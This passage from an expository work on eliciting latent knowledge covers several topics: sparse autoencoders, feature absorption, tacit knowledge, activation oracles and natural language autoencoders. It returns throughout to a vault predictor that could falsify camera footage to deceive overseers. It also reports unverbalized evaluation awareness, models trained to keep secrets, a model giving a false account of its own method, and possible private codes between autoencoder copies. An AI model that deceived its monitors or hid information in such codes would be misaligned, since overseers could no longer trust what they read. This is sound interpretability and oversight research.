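The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the directions coincide. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, the probability that the cosine exceeds ε in size is at most 2 exp(−*d*ε²/2). *N* random directions form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than

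*N*² exp(−*d*ε²/2).

This expression equals 1 when *N* = exp(*d*ε²/4). If the expected number of bad pairs is below 1, at least one choice of directions has no bad pairs, so about exp(*d*ε²/4) directions must fit. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and the estimate is about 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.2, the exponent is four times as large and the estimate is about 6 × 10¹⁷. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the general result that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with ε²*d*.

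A network can use far fewer than 6 × 10¹⁷ features, because small overlaps add up. If ten active features each overlap with an eleventh by 0.1, together they can make the eleventh appear active at full strength. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions a single linear readout needs grows roughly with *k*² if it must work for every combination of *k* active features. For a decoder that searches for the few active features, a number roughly proportional to *k* is enough.

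Computing new features takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a network with *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. For 4,096 neurons, that is one or two million features, ignoring an unknown constant factor.

The amount of information a layer can hold is also limited. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) finds that random codes of this kind hold at most about half a bit per neuron, or some 2,000 bits for 4,096 neurons. Picking out one of 34 million features takes 25 bits, so the layer could specify only about 80 of them at once. A layer can therefore have a very large number of features available but use only a small fraction of them on any one input.

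### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers do not know a trained network's feature directions in advance and have to estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large list, called a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation *x*, the first half of the autoencoder computes how strongly each feature *i* is present:

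*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ).

The second half rebuilds the activation from the features' directions *w*ᵢ:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ.

Training adjusts *e*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ, *c* and *w*ᵢ to minimize the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*w*ᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor ‖*w*ᵢ‖, which is the length of the direction, training could lower the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. Neither term depends on what a feature means or how the network uses it.

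Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features on average were active for any one token (a word or part of a word). About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead" (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left about 12 million. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by another researcher, estimates that the largest dictionary had about 2,800 features per dimension if the model was as wide as GPT-3.

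Later public dictionaries are individually smaller but cover more of each network. *Gemma Scope* (2024) has more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features, many of them probably overlapping. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries of up to about a million features for Gemma 3. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so one dictionary of 256,000 features per layer gives about 16 million features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, while Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported a new variant in June.

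Researchers choose a dictionary's size before training, so none of these figures measures how many concepts the network has. Even the dictionary with 34 million features had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be before the concept got its own feature. They estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion live features. This is a problem for the vault, because any particular way of falsifying a camera feed is likely to be rare. However, information about a concept can be present even if the concept has no feature of its own, because several broad features can jointly pick it out.

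### The cost of labelling

Labelling the 34 million features at one minute each would take about 559,000 hours, or 280 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Leaving out the dead features would reduce this to about 100 person-years, which a large company could afford. But a dictionary with a billion live features would take more than 8,000 person-years, and each new model or layer would need its own labels.

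Language models can do most of this work. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well passages matched the proposed descriptions of four features with straightforward meanings. Passages that strongly activated a feature matched its description well, but those that weakly activated it often did not. The researchers found it harder to measure whether a feature responds whenever its concept is present. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features from their strongest examples creates false confidence, because most passages that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature have nothing to do with the bridge.

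A common test of automated labels has one language model describe a feature from examples, then measures how well a model can use the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. They also report a control experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which dictionaries scored 0.87 even though researchers had frozen part of the autoencoder at its random starting values, or kept the feature directions close to them, and trained only the rest. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful directions. Some other tests do distinguish fully trained dictionaries from these controls. When researchers tried to control a known mechanism in a language model by changing a few features, a dictionary with frozen directions did markedly worse than a fully trained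 one.

The score can also mislead when a feature is rare. Suppose one passage in a thousand activates a feature, and a description of that feature predicts correctly for 90 per cent of the passages that activate it and 90 per cent of those that do not. Among a million passages, the description would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 99,900, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the feature. A label for camera tampering could have this problem, so overseers would still have to check it against cases in which they knew whether tampering had occurred.

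### Whether the features are the model's concepts

Larger dictionaries often split the entries of smaller ones. If the network had a definite list of concepts, they should instead recover more of that list. A "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The network may make these finer distinctions, but the training objective can also cause feature splitting. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, in which a dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on the objective than the best dictionary with two.

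Absorption is a more dangerous error for the vault. Suppose a network has one direction, *g*, for gemstones and another, *d*, at right angles to it, for whatever distinguishes diamonds from other gems. A ruby produces the activation *g* and a diamond produces *g* + *d*. A dictionary with entries *g* and *d* needs both for a diamond, at a penalty of 2λ if each has length 1. A dictionary with entries *g* and *g* + *d* can rebuild the same activations perfectly, but it needs only the second entry for a diamond, whose activation has length √2. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ, so training favors this dictionary. Its "gemstone" entry is active for rubies but not for diamonds, so an overseer who watched only that entry would conclude that a vault containing a diamond held no gem.

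Shi and colleagues give a real example from work by David Chanin and colleagues on the model Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active for words beginning with S but not for "short", because a feature for the word "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter. Across many dictionaries, the highest measured rate of absorption was about 35 per cent, but the measurements covered only spelling and depended on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

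Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders form a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They first inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary to see whether those features could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The training objective favours such compounds because they reduce the number of active features. For three colours and three shapes, six features would be enough, but a dictionary with nine entries such as "blue square" needs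 only one active feature per object instead of two.

Some of what networks represent may not correspond to single directions. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Shi and colleagues report that, in two of the models, copying only the position on that circle from one run into another reproduced most of the effect of copying the whole layer. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a curve with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it, and the features' separate labels would not reveal the circle. But the circle might itself be a compressed form of many ordinary features.

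Newer training methods reduce some of these faults. Matryoshka training, which McDougall and colleagues used, requires the first part of a dictionary to work as a smaller dictionary on its own, and it lowers measured absorption. Another method trains the autoencoder to preserve the network's output as well as its activations. In one experiment, an ordinary dictionary used 593 features for a direction that had almost no effect on the output, while a dictionary trained on the output used two. The lists are also not arbitrary, since when Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries from different random starting points, 94 per cent of the features in the first had a close match in the second. Two dictionaries could agree because both reflect the network or because both have the same bias, as with compounds. To find out which, researchers still have to change features and observe the effect.

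### When the translator outgrows the simulator

The number of features matters for ELK because the direct translator may get longer as the predictor grows, while the human simulator does not. Once the translator is longer than the simulator, ARC's penalty on complicated reporters favors the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question might help the translator, since a simulator needs the whole human model even to answer one question. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a large enough predictor could make even a single-question translator longer than the simulator.

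Some invented figures show when this would happen. Suppose the simulator takes 1 billion bits to write down and the translator is a list of relevant features. Each entry needs 25 bits to identify the feature in a dictionary of 34 million, plus 15 bits for its weight in the answer.

| Features in the predictor | Translator if 1 per cent are relevant (bits) | Translator if 300 are relevant (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
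|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 13 million | 12,000 | 1 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 480 million | 13,500 | 1 billion |
| 34 billion | 17 billion | 15,000 | 1 billion |

If 1 per cent of the features are relevant, the simulator becomes shorter than the translator once the predictor has a little over 2 billion features. If the number of relevant features stays at 300, the translator remains far shorter, because identifying each feature in a dictionary a thousand times larger takes only ten more bits.

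The translator also stays short if it can find the relevant variables by a rule instead of a list. A program that searches every point in space for the diamond is the same length whether there are a thousand points or a trillion. Learned features may require something between a rule and a list. Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings usually point in similar directions, so a translator might refer to a whole group at once.

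A penalty on computing time is somewhat more promising. If the predictor had 10¹³ variables, a translator that had to look at many of them would be slow. But the translator could reuse conclusions the predictor had already reached, while a simulator would have to work through the human model on its own. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some training data would make the translator faster than the simulator, and they left this for further research.

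### How many features one question needs

Everything in the table depends on how many features bear on a question, and the evidence so far is mixed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calculated how much each feature in a language model contributed to particular answers, and found that between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had nonzero scores. These counts are upper limits on how many features matter, since a nonzero score can be tiny.

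Far fewer features were enough in an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues. A classifier was supposed to recognize people's professions but had learned to rely on gender, which matched profession perfectly in its training data. The experimenters identified 67 features that affected its answers, and a person examined them and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group on which the classifier had been least accurate rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. Switching off 55 random features made no difference.

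Answering a question may require few features on each input but many across all inputs. A predictor might represent a theft, a swap and a fire with entirely different features, and a reporter would have to use them all to tell whether the diamond is present. The reporter could be much simpler if the predictor also combined these features into one direction for the diamond's presence. With 4,096 dimensions and 15 bits per weight, specifying that direction would take about 61,000 bits, however many other features there were.

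Language models often do have such directions for concepts that people name in advance. Shi and colleagues report a comparison on 500 concepts in which simple detectors trained on labelled examples worked better than features from sparse autoencoders. Overseers who have only one question may therefore not need to label a dictionary. But those detectors depend on correct labels, which overseers lack for deceptive footage. The models in the comparison had also learned from human text, unlike the vault's predictor.

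The relevant information could also be missing from the dictionary. Anthropic's autoencoders explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. When Marks and colleagues removed the unexplained part from another model, that model performed much worse. A reporter that read only the labelled features might therefore miss information that the predictor's forecast depended on.

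### Brains and vocabularies

One objection to the contrast with scientific revolutions is that it compares the wrong things. Human concepts are also distributed over neurons. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody can list the patterns by which Lavoisier's brain represented oxygen. Priestley did not need such a list to understand Lavoisier, because he had Lavoisier's words and the gas itself. A fair comparison would be between networks and brains, or between the words a model uses and the words a scientific community uses.

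Neural networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can record every activation, rerun the same input and change any value in the network. A language model also already uses our words. Even 12 million live features are not too many for a public vocabulary. The English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles, and many of them, like many of Anthropic's features, are about particular people and places. Readers can find the article they need without knowing all the others.

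The objection is right that having many representations, stored in a distributed way, does not by itself make a network more foreign to us than other people are. But this does not make ELK easier, because a human simulator and a direct translator use the same public vocabulary. To tell them apart, overseers may have to look at something closer to the neurons, and rival scientists never settled a disagreement that way. The successes and failures of Priestley's and Lavoisier's successors are therefore not evidence about whether people can do it. A network's features are also harder to look up than encyclopedia articles, because they have no names until somebody supplies them.

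## Knowledge that was never put into words

People also know many things they have never put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that good cyclists may have no idea, or an "entirely wrong" one, of how they keep a bicycle upright. We recognize a friend at a glance, but any description we could give of their face would fit millions of others.

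Polanyi thought such knowledge could be investigated. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, but a learner who practises them one by one still has to discover how to combine them. He thought pointing at examples left a similar gap, which learners have to fill for themselves.

### Building a laser from instructions

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how knowledge of this kind passed between laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed their members, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory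 with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that somebody building the laser from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too.

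The hosts often could not have said what mattered, because they did not know. One laser builder told Collins that he had four theories of how the devices worked, and that they contradicted each other. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

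Not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. The laboratories competed, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The point about the wire can also be stated in one sentence once somebody has noticed it. Collins later studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that scientists outside Russia took about twenty years to repeat. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he stressed personal contact but also suggested that a small addition to written reports could help others repeat such experiments.

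The laser study does show that people can pass on knowledge that neither side can put into words, provided they work together. The learners worked with the same apparatus, had similar hands and training, and could tell when they had succeeded because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Overseers can't learn this way from the vault's predictor, because its calculations are not actions they could watch and copy.

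### How a model adds 36 and 59

Like Polanyi's cyclist, a language model can do something well and describe it wrongly. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. They found two paths that ran in parallel:

- The approximate path used features for numbers of roughly the right size. They activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activated one for sums near 92.
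- The exact path used only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results and output 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked how it had got its answer, the model's reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers also traced this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate processes. It learned the explanation from text in which people explain their sums, and nothing in that process required the explanation to match the model's own method.

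Asking the model also would not have revealed where else it used the last-digit feature. For example, the feature was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the journal's first volume, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

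Other models appear to add in ways even less like the school method. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating it, much as the small network with the 113-hour clock did. *A geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that adds on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the model gets 0 on a circle with 2 positions, 4 on a circle with 5 and 4 on a circle with 10. Together these give only the last digit, so the model needs larger circles to tell 14 from 4 or 24.

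These methods are unfamiliar, but a few sentences are enough to explain them. They show that a model can describe its own workings incorrectly, but they don't show that those workings are impossible to describe.

### Three reasons why words may be missing

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines "alien concepts" as concepts that a machine can understand but people do not yet, that affect the machine's computation, and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. The paper also describes them as fundamentally incomprehensible to people. This is a stronger condition, since Kuhn learned to understand parts of Aristotle's physics that he held to be untranslatable. It is therefore better to ask separately whether a concept merely lacks a word, would take too long to state, or is beyond human learning.

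There is good evidence that some concepts merely lack a word. The laser builders had no term for a lead that was too long until somebody noticed the problem. The grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's unnamed concepts from examples, and researchers have begun to coin words for such concepts.

Faces are the clearest human example of knowledge that takes too long to put into words. Polanyi mentions that the British police assembled likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, and that even the finished picture was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, but he recognized the man in a film of him walking. So a concept that is too hard to describe in words may still be easy to convey in another way. The evidence for such concepts in neural networks is indirect and comes mainly from attempts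 to compress activations into short texts.

Nobody has demonstrated a machine concept that people cannot learn. This would be hard to do, because a failed lesson may only mean that the teaching was bad. The AlphaZero study could not have found such a concept, because of its teaching test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class, or, in a weaker form, most of it. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no arguments that either form is true and leave the definition of the class to later work.

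Even the strong form of the principle would not be enough for the vault, because it concerns what people could understand given enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices. If a concept took twenty years to learn, the principle could still be true, but the overseers would have to judge tomorrow's plan without understanding that concept.

### Training a copy to answer questions

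A network can be apprenticed to another network in a way that a person cannot. Researchers now train copies of a language model to translate the original's activations into English. A copy has an advantage similar to a visiting laser builder's, because it starts out representing information the same way the original does.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 method called LatentQA. Its inventors gave a model hidden instructions on how to behave in a conversation, for instance like a pirate. They then trained a second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the first model's activations, using the hidden instructions to determine the right answers.

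Karvonen and colleagues trained on a wider range of tasks and called the resulting models activation oracles. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. They also had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the passage that the activations came from. The full training set had about a million examples. To insert an activation *v* into the oracle's input, they changed the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder to

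*h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

The added part always has the same length as *h*, so the oracle receives the direction of *v* but not its size.

They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, and on models trained on facts about 100 invented people. In the second test, the model received only a person's name, and the oracle had to identify, for example, that person's favourite food.

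| Task (Karvonen and colleagues) | Oracle correct (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word | 21 | 4 (best earlier method using activations) |
| State a hidden instruction | 59 | 52 (best earlier method using activations) |
| Recall facts about invented people, open models | about 14 | about 5 (oracle without training) |

Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35 per cent on the invented people, though the additional training tasks made no clear difference there. These scores are low, but the invented people are an important test because the answers appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that when the answers are in the text, an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that. In the vault example, such an oracle would be a human simulator that reconstructs the footage and answers from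 it.

Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles, which they did not train to express uncertainty, often give an answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. If an oracle had a blind spot for tampering, users could not tell from its output whether it had missed tampering or there was none to find.

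### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are unavailable for whatever people do not yet know about a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by using two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a short English description *d*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

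‖*h* − *R*(*d*)‖²,

where *R*(*d*) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers divide this error by the error from always guessing the average activation, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction therefore scores 1, and the constant guess scores 0.

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training the verbalizer to imitate another model's summaries of the text. This alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. They tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

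The descriptions had to be shorter than 500 tokens, so the missing 20 to 40 per cent is the closest thing to a measurement of what takes too long to state. It is rough because some of the gap may come from imperfect training, and because a neural network rebuilt the activations from the descriptions and may get more out of them than a person would.

The descriptions did reveal things the models had not written. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured a plan the model was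 using.

They also looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The signs also appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, but rewriting the tests to be more realistic reduced the signs or left them unchanged, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real in the model.

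### Fluent descriptions that are false

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and training did not reduce their share. Most of these errors get the theme right but a detail wrong. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records said the passage cited a particular royal chronicle, which it did not. Such errors can survive training because a nearly correct statement can still help to reconstruct the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual statements, reconstruction worsened most after the loss of true statements, less after the loss of false statements related to the text, and least after the loss of unrelated false ones.

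The researchers trust general themes more than details, and they give more weight to statements that recur across a text. They derived these rules from statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. It is much harder to establish whether the rules hold equally well for statements about what a model is planning or believes.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can bring out knowledge that the model has but cannot state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book excerpt and the native language of an essay's author. The model received either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.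 This resembles Polanyi's tacit knowledge, but the knowledge could be put into words, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen when given only the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the false statements by using another model to reward true statements and penalize false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Longer training without these rewards raised the reconstruction score but made the descriptions worse at revealing the period of a book or a method the model had used on a mathematics problem, so a higher score does not always mean a more useful description.

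Neither longer training nor a better design helped on a test where the descriptions had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title, between identifying and explaining. For example, a description might correctly mention a sum that ends in 5 without indicating how the model arrived at it.

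### Whether models can report on themselves

If a model could examine its own activations, overseers might not need a second model to read them. But in the addition example, the model's account of its method was fluent and wrong. To test whether a model can ever report its internal states accurately, experimenters need a state whose content they already know. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such states by adding the activation pattern for a chosen concept while a model was working, then asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Models sometimes reported an intrusion and named the concept, and the best did so in about a fifth of trials.

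Karvonen and colleagues also cite a finding that models trained to explain their own computations explained them better than other models did. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. But this access is unreliable, and Lindsey's method works only for concepts that the experimenter can name and plant in the model. If a model reported a state for which people have no word, nobody could check whether the report was right.

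Humans can fail in the same way while their knowledge remains detectable. Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects soon began to anticipate a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned. Their reactions were a better guide to which syllables led to shocks than their answers were.

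### Asking only about the diamond

The overseers could do the same. They want to know whether the diamond is in the room, not how the predictor represents diamonds. If the predictor represents the diamond's presence as a single direction, a probe could read it. Probes have recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones.

Oracles can answer narrow questions too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked one whether a model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment". The experimenters compared the scores that the oracle gave to the two words, and they asked the question with the words in both orders in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. The result is a number, which leaves no room for the oracle to add invented or mistaken details.

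But narrow questions are easier to answer correctly by luck. Suppose an oracle reads the activation correctly in 30 per cent of cases and answers at random in the rest. It will be right 65 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, but only 33.5 per cent of the time if it has to pick one word out of 20, so a correct answer to the harder question is much better evidence that it has read something. A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted their oracles' scores by as much as 10 per cent, and that oracles confidently made up reasons for a model's behaviour. The researchers give more weight to a description that mentions something unprompted. An unprompted mention of a replica in a description of the predictor's state would be stronger evidence than a "yes" to the question of whether there was one.

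Checking a narrow answer is harder when the footage is false. Collins met a similar problem in 1972, when he turned from studying lasers to studying gravitational wave detectors. Everyone could see whether a laser worked, but scientists disagreed about whether a good detector should be finding waves at all, so they could not use the results to decide which detectors were good. Overseers can test a probe or an oracle on ordinary footage much as the laser builders tested a laser. To test them on footage that a plan has falsified, overseers need some vaults in which an inspector has looked at the pedestal.
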